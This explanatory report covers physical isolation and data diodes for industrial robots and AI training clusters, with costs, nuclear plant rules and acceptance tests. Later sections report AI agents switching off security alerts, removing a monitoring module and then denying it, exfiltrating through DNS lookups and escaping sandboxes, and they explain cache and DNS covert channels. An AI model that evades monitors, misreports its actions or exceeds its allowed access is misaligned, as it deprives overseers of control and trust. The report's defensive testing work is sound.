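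Some products sold for the same purpose give a weaker guarantee. A "logical" diode enforces the direction in software. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump lets confirmations travel back, which makes transfers more reliable, but an intruder who controls both sides could hide information in them. Other products combine several diodes to carry web traffic in both directions. A buyer should ask whether any signal can return and, if not, what prevents it.

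### Which way the diode points

An outward diode protects a machine from hijacking. The operator of a dam, for example, can publish the water flow for people living downstream, while nobody outside can send a command to the floodgates. The diode does not keep the dam's data secret.

An inward diode protects secrets by letting data into a network but not out over that link. An intelligence agency, for example, can use one to bring public information into a classified network. But malicious software can enter with the information and still damage or delete data there.

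People who carry discs by hand have the same priorities. Staff on classified networks usually check outgoing data most strictly, while operators of industrial equipment are stricter about incoming data.

The chemical plant could put an outward diode between the robot's base station and the office network. Office staff could then watch the recordings, but an intruder on one of their computers could not command the robot. An inward diode on the cluster that holds model weights would let packages in and keep the weights from leaving through the same connection.

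The cluster's engineers also need logs, and sending them out would require a second diode pointing outward. With both diodes, an intruder could send instructions inside a package and receive answers inside a log. This would be slower and riskier for the intruder than an ordinary connection, but the hardware would no longer prevent it. The developer would have to rely on checking the packages and limiting the logs.

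### One-way links at nuclear plants

In a 2022 draft guide, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described an acceptable design with five security levels, of which Level 4 is the most protected. Level 4 contains the computers that support safety and security, along with any equipment that could harm those functions if an intruder took it over. Data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3, and from Level 3 to Level 2. NRC staff prefer to enforce these one-way links with hardware rather than software, using a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other. Some critical computers have no data connection to anything else.

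The NRC published the final version of *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* in February 2023. It is guidance, so a plant may propose another method. The underlying regulation, from 2009, requires every plant to protect these computers and follow an NRC-approved security plan.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that 54 of the 55 operating plants based their plans on an industry template called NEI 08-09. Tripwire's *What Is NEI 08-09*, a security vendor's explanation, says the template uses one-way devices to separate the highest-risk levels from the rest. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from NEI, the industry body behind the template, also lists air gaps among the ways plants isolate critical systems. Once the NRC approves a plan, the plant must carry it out,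 including any one-way links it specifies.

The NRC does not consider a diode sufficient by itself. Its draft guide lists four ways around one: equipment tampered with before delivery, portable drives and devices, wireless links, and a person on site. The NRC therefore treats a thumb drive carried between two computers as an indirect connection. Plugging in a laptop for maintenance can also bring a computer under the rules. Plants are supposed to protect a standalone computer as carefully as a networked one, because a drive with malicious code can infect either.

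Since 2022, inspectors have completed two rounds of inspections and identified hundreds of performance deficiencies, several per plant on average. The inspections also cover matters such as monitoring and how plants manage changes to their equipment, so the total doesn't measure how often an isolated computer was exposed.

The NRC is now reconsidering its security rules. Its June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), is meant to reduce the burden on plants where appropriate. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists a new revision of the cybersecurity guide among the documents released with the proposal.

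The NRC's separate draft, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), covers plants that choose an alternative set of rules. Under this draft, data diodes "may be used" to limit how far a network extends, and each plant decides much of its protection by analysing what an attack could do. The draft also allows for reactors that people operate remotely. An outward diode would prevent remote operation because it would block incoming commands. The NRC would instead expect the plant to ensure that remote control gives attackers no route over wired or wireless networks, which is much harder to show than the absence of a light source that could send data inward.

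### Attacks that crossed the gap

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program security researchers discovered in 2010. It had infected computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has formally acknowledged it.

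CPO Magazine quotes Ray Kelly of the software security company Black Duck, who says that Stuxnet entered Natanz on a USB drive. This is the usual account, but there is no official one, and who carried the drive in remains disputed. Once inside, Stuxnet could operate without outside commands, because it already contained instructions for recognising the right equipment and sabotaging it. Strict checks on outgoing data would therefore not have prevented the damage, and the plant would have had to stop Stuxnet from entering.

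Spies have a harder task because they also need to get data out. The Slovak security company ESET studied 17 sets of malicious software that attackers had built for air-gapped networks over 15 years. *ESET analyses malicious frameworks targeting physically isolated networks* (Williams, 2021) reported that these were all the sets known at the time. According to SecurityWeek, all 17 used USB drives and attacked only Windows computers.

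ESET's definition shaped the sample behind this pattern. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) counts only software that gave the attacker a hidden, offline way to communicate with the isolated system. This leaves out bribed employees who copy files by hand and devices altered before delivery. The sample also excludes anything that nobody has discovered. The Windows finding is weak evidence that Linux is safer, because it may only reflect which systems the victims used and where security companies looked.

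Four of the 17 appeared in 2020. SecurityWeek presents this as proof of growing interest among attackers, but better detection could also explain the increase.

In October 2024, ESET disclosed a more recent case involving a spy group called GoldenJackal. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group stole sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, again with USB drives. According to CPO Magazine, nobody has established how the group first got into each target. The security company Kaspersky had earlier found the group using malicious Word documents and fake Skype installers, which suggests that the first victims may have been ordinary online computers.

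To steal files, GoldenJackal needed a drive that travelled to the isolated computers and back. If each drive had stayed there, malicious software could still have reached the computers, but the stolen files would not have come out on the same drive. A rule against reusing drives costs little and works even if the scanner doesn't recognize the software.

ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas also blames outdated systems and poor employee habits. Isolated computers often run old software because updating them takes effort, and malicious software that arrives on a drive can exploit old flaws just as well. ESET recommends up-to-date security software on these computers. It sells such software, but the advice is sound if somebody carries the updates in.

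### Leaks without a cable or a drive

A computer gives off heat, light, sound and weak radio waves as it works. Researchers have shown that malicious software can use these emissions as covert channels to send data to a nearby receiver. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel did many of the experiments.

Published speeds range from a few bits an hour to several thousand bits a second. At the slow end, Guri's group sent up to 8 bits an hour between two computers 40 cm apart. The group also sent 13 to 60 bytes a second to a mobile phone up to 7 metres away. Most distances are a few metres, but in 2018 other researchers reported reaching 100 metres by misusing a chip meant for contactless payments.

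Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 32 hours at 8 bits an hour and about half a second at 60 bytes a second. A terabyte of model weights would take more than 60 years even at 4,000 bits a second.

To use these channels, an attacker normally has to get malicious software onto the isolated computer, and also needs a receiver close by. Somebody who can arrange both can often find an easier way to take the data. None of the 17 sets of malicious software that ESET studied relied on these channels instead of USB drives. That gives most organisations good reason to deal with their USB drives first, though it doesn't prove that nobody uses the other channels, because such a leak may leave no trace.

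The defences are fairly simple. The developer can put the test room in the middle of the building, away from public areas, and ban phones and other personal devices from it. Technicians can remove speakers, microphones and wireless chips that the servers don't need. A metal enclosure around the room blocks most radio leaks, though it costs more and works poorly if the door is left open. These measures would be excessive for the chemical plant's robot but may be worthwhile for a room that holds a master encryption key.

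### What an intruder has left to work with

| Route | What somebody has to do | What can cross | What investigators can find later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live network link | Nothing, once the link exists | Data in both directions, within seconds | Network logs, if the intruder hasn't altered them |
| Carried disc or drive | Bring it in and open it | Up to many terabytes a trip | The disc and its entry in the record |
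| Data diode | Nothing, once it is installed | Data in one direction | Logs on each side |
| Maintenance laptop | Plug it in | Data in both directions while connected | The visit, if somebody recorded it |
| Altered equipment | Install it | Whatever the attacker built in | The part itself, though the change may be hard to see |
| Covert channel | Infect the computer and place a receiver nearby | Small amounts of data over a short distance | Often nothing |

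An air gap removes the live link, which leaves an intruder with fewer and slower routes. A drive can carry a lot of data across the gap, but the intruder has to wait for it to return to see the result of an attempt. On a live network, an intruder can try something, see the result and adjust within seconds. If a drive makes one round trip a day, ten attempts take ten days, and each gives somebody another chance to notice.

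Visibility is a less certain advantage, because guards can see a drive but not what is on it. ProjectSauron, a spying program that used hidden areas on USB drives, went undiscovered for about five years until 2016.

Each transfer also depends on people. A firewall applies its rules consistently, even when they are wrong, but a technician in a hurry may skip the second scan or borrow a colleague's USB stick. If nothing goes wrong, the shortcut becomes easier to repeat.

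The developer can reduce this dependence by designing the transfer to fail if someone skips a step. For example, the developer can have the checking computer in the test room add its own signature to every package that passes, and configure the servers to install only packages with that signature. The developer can also block or remove the USB sockets on every server and make the checking computer the only one that can read discs. Someone with administrator access could still override the signature rule, so the people who carry packages in should not have that access.

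## What physical isolation costs to run

Paying a technician to transfer data on discs is one of the smaller costs of running an isolated computing site. The site also needs its own support staff, its own copies of the engineers' tools and a stock of spare parts. Engineers also get less done while they wait for things from outside. Published figures for these costs are scarce, so anyone planning a site has to start with assumptions and work out which ones most affect the total.

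### One-off and yearly costs

| Item | Paid once | Paid every year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on the premises | Secure offices near the servers | Guards, technicians and security analysts on shifts |
| Tools and code stores | Servers to hold the internal copies | Licences, and work to keep the copies current |
| Patching | A spare server for trying out patches | Technicians' time and extra downtime |
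| Outside support | Training for the site's own staff | Supplier visits and longer repairs |
| Spare parts | The first stock | Replacements, including for drives the site has to destroy |
| Slower work | Moving existing projects inside | Time that engineers and servers spend waiting |

Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works about 1,750 of them. Requiring two people at all times raises this to ten. At an assumed $250,000 each, ten employees cost $2.5 million a year, whether the site has 40 servers or 4,000.

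A company's security team normally watches all its sites over the network, which it can't do across an air gap. A data diode that only sends data out would let the team read the isolated site's logs without opening a way in. But the team couldn't stop a job through the diode, so it would still need someone in the building it could phone.

Engineers working on an isolated network need internal copies of their code, packages, manuals and bug tracker. Many also rely on AI coding assistants that run on a supplier's servers. The developer would have to persuade each supplier to install its product on the isolated network, or do without it. An AI company can run its own model there instead, though this uses chips that could be used for research.

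Patching takes less labour than people may expect. If two technicians each spend three days a month on it, that is 72 working days a year. Downtime can cost more than the labour. If each monthly round stops the servers for eight hours longer than online patching would, the site loses 96 hours a year, or 1.1 per cent of its computing time.

Spares are a bigger purchase. A cluster of 400 servers with eight AI chips each would have about 12 chip failures every four weeks if 5 per cent of the chips failed in a year. If inspecting a delivery takes four weeks, 20 spare chips would be enough about 98 times in 100, and would cost $600,000 at $30,000 each. Repairs also take longer because the supplier can't log in to diagnose a fault. A failed drive that held model weights can't be returned under warranty.

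### The dispute over AI training centres

According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune in October 2026 that air-gapping would in effect require research teams to work inside data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He mainly objected to this overhead, which he considered huge, and wasn't sure the security gain justified it for a company acting alone.

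This objection is strongest for a company whose researchers work far from its chips. The cluster's engineers work in the same building as their servers, so an air gap would mainly stop them from working from home. A company with distant data centres could build guarded offices in the cities where its researchers live and connect them by encrypted links, as the SL5 Task Force's draft standard allows. The researchers would not have to move, but the company would have to guard every office as carefully as the data centre.

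OpenAI's anonymous security engineer pointed to a different difficulty, which is that thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments. Suppose that 2,000 researchers each need one new package a week and a technician spends half an hour on each package. The company would need about 30 technicians, which an organisation of that size can afford. But if each researcher loses half a day a week waiting, the company loses the work of 200 researchers, which costs far more than the technicians. Copying in whole collections of packages in advance can reduce the waiting, but researchers will still sometimes need something that nobody expected.

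Defence and intelligence bodies have dealt with these problems for decades. Their programmers write software on isolated networks, use internal copies of their tools and leave their phones outside. This shows that skilled engineers can work behind an air gap, but not that an AI company could afford to work that way. A government body can accept slow work for the sake of secrecy, and it seldom loses customers to a faster rival. Adler's objection is about cost, so the military precedent answers only part of it.

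How much isolation disrupts work also depends on when a company starts. A developer that starts early can try out remote offices and fix the worst delays one at a time. If it waits for an emergency, its security staff will probably just ban remote work and leave the researchers to cope.

Adler's doubt is about one company acting alone. If all the leading developers isolated their training, each would still pay for it, but none would fall behind the others. In September he had told Fortune (2026) that AI needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and serious preventative controls. He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit.

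Companies have accepted cheaper restrictions without waiting for an agreement. Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations in October, when it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It judged that the cases in that report had minimal real-world impact. OpenAI moved its training to an offline copy of the web. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* describes this as a compromise, because OpenAI's researchers still run their experiments remotely while the models can access only the offline copy. OpenAI thus avoids the expense Adler described, but it keeps a network path that it must protect with software.

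Some people who call for an air gap want it only for test environments, not whole data centres. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that the right place to test OpenAI's July agents would have been "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Saxe, another specialist quoted in Scientific American, thought OpenAI probably should have air-gapped its test environment, though he said he didn't know the details of its setup. A test environment needs fewer people and chips than a training centre, so a company could follow their advice and still agree with Adler about training.

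According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI had already air-gapped parts of its infrastructure to protect critical data and blocked internet connections by default elsewhere in its internal systems. It had also separated code, data and even conversations between teams on projects such as its o1 model. Teams separated this way may duplicate each other's work because they can't talk.

### Less realistic tests

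Isolation can also make a test less informative. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet ?*, which draws on reporting by The Verge, points out that a test in a sealed sandbox can't show how an agent would behave around live servers, real login systems or other agents. The article presents this as a trade-off, since nobody disputes that engineers can isolate an agent.

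In August 2026, companies were debating whether to connect tests of hacking skills to the internet because isolation makes them less realistic, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). The lost realism matters most when a developer wants to know what an agent does to strangers' computers, and little when the question is whether a model can find a flaw in a particular program, because engineers can copy that program onto the isolated machines. A developer should therefore decide how much the loss matters for each test, and not assume that all of them need the live internet.

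### Isolated AI systems that already exist

Governments already run powerful AI models on isolated networks. In May 2024, Microsoft disclosed that it had spent 18 months putting OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files there but couldn't learn from them. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Google began offering its Gemini models on an air-gapped version of its cloud in 2025.

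These customers run finished models that the companies trained elsewhere. Running a model is much easier to isolate than training one, because the software seldom has to change. The weights go in once, on one or a few drives, and the people who use the answers are already inside, so little has to leave. A team that trains a new model needs far more chips and keeps bringing in large amounts of data.

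Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on an organisation's own data, falls between the two. An agency fine-tuning a model on secret documents already has them inside and needs only a fairly stable set of programs. But it still needs engineers who are allowed into the building, and the model's supplier can't easily help when something goes wrong.

A classified network may also be less isolated than Shirey's definition requires, because it can join many buildings over encrypted lines. A scientist at another laboratory can then use the model without travelling to it. This avoids much of the overhead Adler describes, but everyone on the network becomes a possible insider.

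The main published argument for isolating finished models is *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. It recommends air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. It contrasts this with cloud services, whose providers can see everything a customer asks, and gives the example of Samsung, whose secret source code leaked through ChatGPT. It also cites data protection laws and the risk of depending on foreign companies for intelligence and decision support.

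An organisation could get several of these benefits without an air gap. If Samsung's engineers had used a model on the company's own servers behind a firewall, their code would not have gone to OpenAI. An air gap adds protection if somebody breaks through the firewall. It does less against two other risks that Viggh and Tsagaratos raise. A model keeps its hidden biases when a technician moves it to an isolated room. If staff bring in a document containing a prompt injection, an instruction hidden there by an attacker, the model can still follow it. The air gap would only make it harder for the model to send anything back to the attacker.

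### What software measures cost

A developer that keeps its network connection has to pay for other protection, such as monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitored. Inference, which means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, is a large part of training an agent because the agent has to attempt a task before anyone can score the attempt.

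The monitoring has several stages. A detector checks the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and passes possible problems to AI investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It also monitors all other tool use by its more capable Astra model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the 20% figure reflects internal research.

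The estimate of a fifth applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing. If monitored inference takes up half of a cluster, the overhead is 10 per cent of the cluster's computing. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between types of work. The estimate leaves out the safety, security and research staff who have to respond to the most serious alerts.

Agents can interfere with the warnings this money buys. Clubic reports that in early October two OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring during ordinary programming tasks. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI concluded that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission. A developer that relies on monitoring therefore also has to pay to keep the agents' code away from the monitors.

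Testing the barriers is another recurring expense. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) reproduces a post in which OpenAI said it had reserved "substantial compute" for agents that continuously attack its own defences, but did not specify how much. The company also runs a simulated attack campaign before each major training run.

The largest one-off cost may be rebuilding systems already in use. OpenAI's planned measures for Astra included isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Later in August, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its most advanced research. Many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and safety research was moved first. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer and paused its most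 advanced training again for eleven days in September. It also decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet on 20 September.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that this took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Assuming each engineer costs $400,000 a year, five months of their time cost $25 million. Not all of that went on network restrictions, but the move shows that software measures can also take many people away from a company's main business.

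### A budget for the AI cluster

Suppose the cluster's 400 servers cost $36 million a year, including electricity and the building, and 60 engineers who use them cost $400,000 each, or $24 million. The developer then spends $60 million a year on research. It compares three designs:

- With a software restriction, the engineers work over a network behind a firewall and a proxy.
- With a separate network, packages arrive each day through an inward data diode, and a technician carries approved results out on disc.
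- With a full air gap, everything crosses on disc, and two people are on site day and night.

The next table gives the extra yearly cost of each design in millions of dollars. Everything in brackets is an assumption except OpenAI's 20 per cent. The budget also assumes that half of the cluster's computing is inference that needs monitoring and each extra employee costs $250,000.

| Yearly cost | Software restriction | Separate network | Full air gap |
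|---|---|---|---|
| Extra staff | 1.5 (6 people) | 2.5 (10 people) | 4.5 (18 people) |
| Monitoring | 3.6 (20% overhead) | 1.8 (10% overhead) | 1.8 (10% overhead) |
| Duplicate tools and spares | 0 (none) | 1.0 (lump sum) | 1.5 (lump sum) |
| Work lost to delays | 1.2 (2% of research) | 4.8 (8% of research) | 12.0 (20% of research) |
| Total | 6.3 | 10.1 | 19.8 |

The two isolated designs still need monitoring, because an agent could attack other machines inside. The budget halves the overhead because it assumes the developer can check less of the activity when no agent has a live route out. It also assumes one-off costs of $1 million, $4 million and $10 million respectively for building work and equipment. The four-year totals are about $26 million, $44 million and $89 million.

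The totals depend mostly on how much work is lost to delays. Without that row, the software restriction costs $5.1 million a year, the separate network $5.3 million and the full air gap $7.8 million. With delays included, the air gap's total is $19.8 million, but it falls to $10.8 million if research slows by only 5 per cent and rises to $28.8 million if research slows by 35 per cent. Increasing the number of extra staff by half would add only about $2 million.

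The developer can measure how much isolation would slow its engineers before building anything. It could ask a few of them to work for a month with only the packages and tools that an isolated site would have, and compare how much they finish with what they normally do. The trial might overestimate the slowdown, because the engineers would still be learning to plan ahead, but it would be better than a guess.

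A forced pause could make the software restriction more expensive than a separate network. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total. If an incident stopped all work on the cluster for 25 days in a year, the developer would lose $4.1 million of research. That would bring the cost of the software restriction to $10.4 million, slightly more than a separate network that avoided the pause. A full air gap that avoided the pause would be cheaper than both only if it slowed research by less than about 4 per cent. These figures probably overstate the loss, since some of the engineers and servers could do other work during a pause.

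The developer can save more by isolating fewer computers. Suppose it air-gaps only a test room with 40 servers and six engineers, staffed in office hours. The research in that room costs $6 million a year, so losing 20 per cent of it costs $1.2 million. Three extra staff cost $750,000, and duplicate tools and spares might cost $300,000. With monitoring, the total is about $2.4 million a year, roughly an eighth of the cost of air-gapping the whole cluster. The other 54 engineers would keep their network connection.

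## Testing whether the isolation holds

A developer that spends $2.4 million a year on an air-gapped test room needs evidence that the room has no outside connection, and the plant needs similar evidence about its robot. Both can get it from an acceptance test, a fixed series of checks that the owner runs before first using a system and repeats when something changes.

### The robot's test

The first three steps check that the machine has no usable radio on board and that there is no open network at the base. A tether isolates the machine only if both conditions hold.

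| Step | Pass | Failure | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every radio and receiver | The boards hold none | A part nobody can identify, or a radio that software has merely switched off | Any repair or new part |
| Measure emissions during work | Only electrical noise from motors and computers | A burst on a Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile frequency | Any repair or software update |
| Check what the base station joins | The robot's cable and the listed equipment | A second network cable, working Wi-Fi or somebody's phone | Any new device or setting, and every month |
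| Cut the cable in motion | The robot stops within the marked distance, sounds an alarm and waits for a person | It drives on, restarts by itself or looks for Wi-Fi | Any update, or a change of speed, load or floor |
| Follow the stored data | A marked recording turns up only in the listed places | A copy on a laptop, in a backup or in a supplier's account | Any new storage, backup or user |

Technicians have to open the covers to look for radios, because a satellite receiver gives off almost no signal and a dormant modem gives off none. They photograph each circuit board and look up every chip and antenna connector. Sometimes one chip contains both a radio and a processor that the robot needs. Removing the antenna only shortens the radio's range, so the robot fails this step until the supplier provides a different board.

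A technician measures the robot's radio emissions with a spectrum analyser, which displays signal strength at each frequency. A reading with the robot switched off gives the background level. The next reading should cover a whole day of rounds, charging and restarts, since a modem might report only once a day. A two-minute check could have missed even the Unitree G1, which reported every five minutes. The technician should also set up a Wi-Fi network with the name and password that the robot used before, because a silent radio may respond to a network it recognises.

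At the base station, the technician checks the sockets and then the operating system's list of network connections, because a Wi-Fi chip has no socket. An operator who charges a phone from the computer's USB port may unknowingly give the computer a mobile connection.

To trace where the robot's data goes, someone holds a card with a random number in front of its camera. A week later, a technician searches the base station, the office network, the backups and the maintenance laptop for the recording of the card. Searching by the file's fingerprint also finds renamed copies.

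### When the cable breaks

The robot must stop if it loses the cable connection, even if its main computer has crashed. In a common design, the base sends a short message, called a heartbeat, ten times a second. A simple controller next to the motors stops them if several heartbeats in a row don't arrive.

The time the controller waits matters more than the brakes. At 1 metre per second, a robot that waits half a second and then slows by 1 metre per second every second travels:

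0.5 m while waiting + 0.5 m while braking = 1 m

If the robot waited five seconds before treating a silent connection as dead, it would travel 5.5 m. Ordinary network software can wait minutes, so the plant should measure how far the robot travels after a disconnection rather than rely on the supplier's claim that it "stops on disconnection".

The technician can put a cheap spare lead between the base and the main cable and cut the lead instead of the cable. The first cut should be made with the robot at full speed. Separate later cuts should be made while it is on a ramp, while it is turning and while it is winding in its cable, since a sudden stop during winding could leave the reel pulling on the cable.

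Partial failures need separate tests. If the light source on the robot fails, commands still arrive but the operator loses video and can't see where the robot is going. Both ends should therefore treat the loss of either direction as the loss of the whole link. A loose connector may also cause the link to drop and return every few seconds. The robot should stay stopped until a person restarts it, even if the link returns.

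If the plant's operators don't want the robot to stop in front of a fire door, it needs a rule for rolling slowly to the next clear spot using its own sensors, and the technician has to test that too. The spectrum analyser should stay on during all these trials, because a hidden fallback to Wi-Fi may appear only when the cable fails.

### The cluster's test

The isolation has failed if the air-gapped test room has any contact with the outside, or if the rest of the cluster has any contact that is not on the approved list.

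| Step | Pass | Failure | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the cables | Somebody has found both ends of every cable | A cable that disappears into a wall or ceiling | Any new device or building work, and every three months |
| Compare the plan with the real network | The same devices and links in both | An unlisted device, or a listed one that nobody can find | Any new device or service |
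| Attempt outside contact | The testers' outside server records nothing | Anything arrives, even if the job inside received an error | Any new service or setting, and before each test of a model's hacking skills |
| Check name lookup and time services | No lookup leaves, and the clocks follow a source on the site | A lookup arrives outside, or a clock follows an internet server | Any change to either service |
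| Time a full stop | All jobs end within the limit, both automatically and by hand | Either method is late, or jobs start again | Any change to monitoring, job software or the staff rota |

Tracing the cables is tedious but practical. The 40-server test room has 120 cables, three per server, and a pair of technicians spending two minutes on each would finish in four hours. The whole cluster would take them a working week. They should include the cables to the management controllers, the power strips (many of which have network sockets), the cameras and the door locks.

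A network scan finds only the devices that answer it, so the technicians should also read the network switches' records, which list the hardware addresses seen at each socket.

For the third step, the testers set up an internet server that records every contact. They then run an ordinary job on the cluster, with the same permissions as a model's code, and try to reach that server through every service the job can use, including the package store, logging and login. They give each attempt its own number so they can tell which ones arrived. They should try both the older and newer internet address systems (IPv4 and IPv6), because an administrator may have blocked only one.

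Testing the isolation beforehand could have prevented a break-in that OpenAI describes. In an outside evaluation, its models were supposed to be offline while they attacked a fictional target. But a wrong setting left the environment online, and the target's name happened to match a real website, so a model broke into the real site.

Name lookup needs a separate check because it can carry messages even where web traffic is blocked. To reach a site, a computer sends the site's name to a name server, which looks up the numerical address. If the server doesn't have the address, it may forward the query over the internet to a server run by whoever controls that name. Code on the isolated computer can therefore send data out by putting it in the name, and the reply can bring data back. OpenAI's model used this method in September to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to Diario TI's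 *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers and limited lookups to approved names and record types.

Testers can check whether DNS lookups leave the cluster by registering a domain, running its name server themselves, and looking up a random subdomain from inside the cluster. They have to check the name server's logs, because the job may get an error even when its query got out.

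Servers also need matching clocks, and many set them by exchanging messages with a server on the internet. An isolated site can keep its own reference clock and have a technician correct it. A satellite receiver on the roof would be more accurate, but it would bring a radio signal back into the isolated system.

To time a full stop, a manager starts a harmless job, triggers a false alert and measures the time until the last process ends. Some drills should take place without warning, at night or on a Sunday. Both the automatic and manual stops need drills, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September.

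The limit should depend on how much data the developer can tolerate losing. At 1 Mbit/s, a gigabyte takes about two and a quarter hours to transfer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's target is an alert within 30 minutes, which would leave staff about an hour and three-quarters to stop the job before the whole gigabyte is out.

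### What a run of clean trials proves

If every attempt to get out fails, the true success rate is probably low, and a simple rule gives a limit. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence makes this equal to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3:

upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

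If 300 attempts produce no breach, the upper limit on the breach rate is 1 per cent. At any higher rate, 300 attempts without a breach would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Clean attempts | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

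A limit of 1 per cent is reassuring only if attempts are rare. An AI agent can make hundreds in an hour.

The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty emergency stops of the robot are nearly independent, because the wheels, floor and timing vary each time. But a firewall that blocks a request once will block the identical request every time, so 300 repeats give about as much evidence as one. Testers need 300 different methods, and even those may not be independent, because they may all fail for the same reason.

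The rule gives almost no information about a more capable attacker, because the limit applies to the kind of attempt that the testers made. If they worked through a list of known tricks, an intruder who knows of one flaw that isn't on the list may succeed every time, even against a system that passed its tests, as OpenAI's July sandbox had.

The result also does not carry over to a changed system. A new setting can create an opening that none of the earlier attempts could have found, so the count of attempts has to restart at zero. If administrators make 20 changes a month, a full series of attempts has to fit into about a day and a half, so in practice a program has to run it.

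A test that finds no openings could be faulty. A colleague can check by planting openings that lead only to a dummy server, without telling the testers where they are. Testers who find 18 of 20 planted openings have probably missed some real ones too.

### OpenAI's tests of October 2026

In the largest known test of this kind, OpenAI says it gave isolated copies of its own research infrastructure to teams of AI agents running on its models with the best hacking skills. According to Diario TI, the agents also received source code and details of the settings. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal boundaries and passing information between environments that were supposed to be separate. The test used hundreds of billions of tokens.

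The agents found serious weaknesses, including some that let them escape from virtual machines and others that gave them limited internet access through internal services. In one experiment, models in separate virtual machines exchanged test secrets through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the machines shared. One model changed the cache's contents, and the other measured how quickly it could read from the cache. Putting the two models on separate servers would have closed this covert channel, but removing every network cable would not have. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and added checks for models that try to coordinate.

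In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI said the agents had found no internet route that they could both exploit easily and hide from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that would have set off an alarm. The number of tokens is also weak evidence that the isolation held, because it doesn't show how many independent attempts the agents made.

The agents found fewer weaknesses as the campaign went on. The fixes may have worked, or the agents may have run out of attacks to try. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today. Tests on a copy can also miss a wrong setting that exists only in the original, and a wrong setting caused the September breach.

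OpenAI ran the test itself and published the result while explaining why it had resumed training. Outsiders have confirmed one part of its account. The flaws the agents found included one in Brotli, compression software that many web servers use. The makers of Node.js, one of the affected programs, rated it a high-severity flaw and credited OpenAI's researchers, and the security company Imperva exploited it. This is good evidence that the agents can find real flaws, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI's isolation now works.

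The closest thing to an outside check was a review of OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

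OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood in July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. Their findings still bear on the October claim, because relying on monitors to catch the use of a route is safe only if the route is actually being monitored.

### Who should check

The people who built a system can run the daily checks, since they know it best and are on site, but they shouldn't be the only ones to run the full acceptance test. An engineer who forgot about a management network while building the cluster will probably forget it again while testing. At the plant, a technician from another site could test the robot in a day. For model weights that a state might want to steal, the developer should bring in outside testers.

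Outside testers find more flaws when they can see the system's design. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more work, CAISI found a way past those protections.

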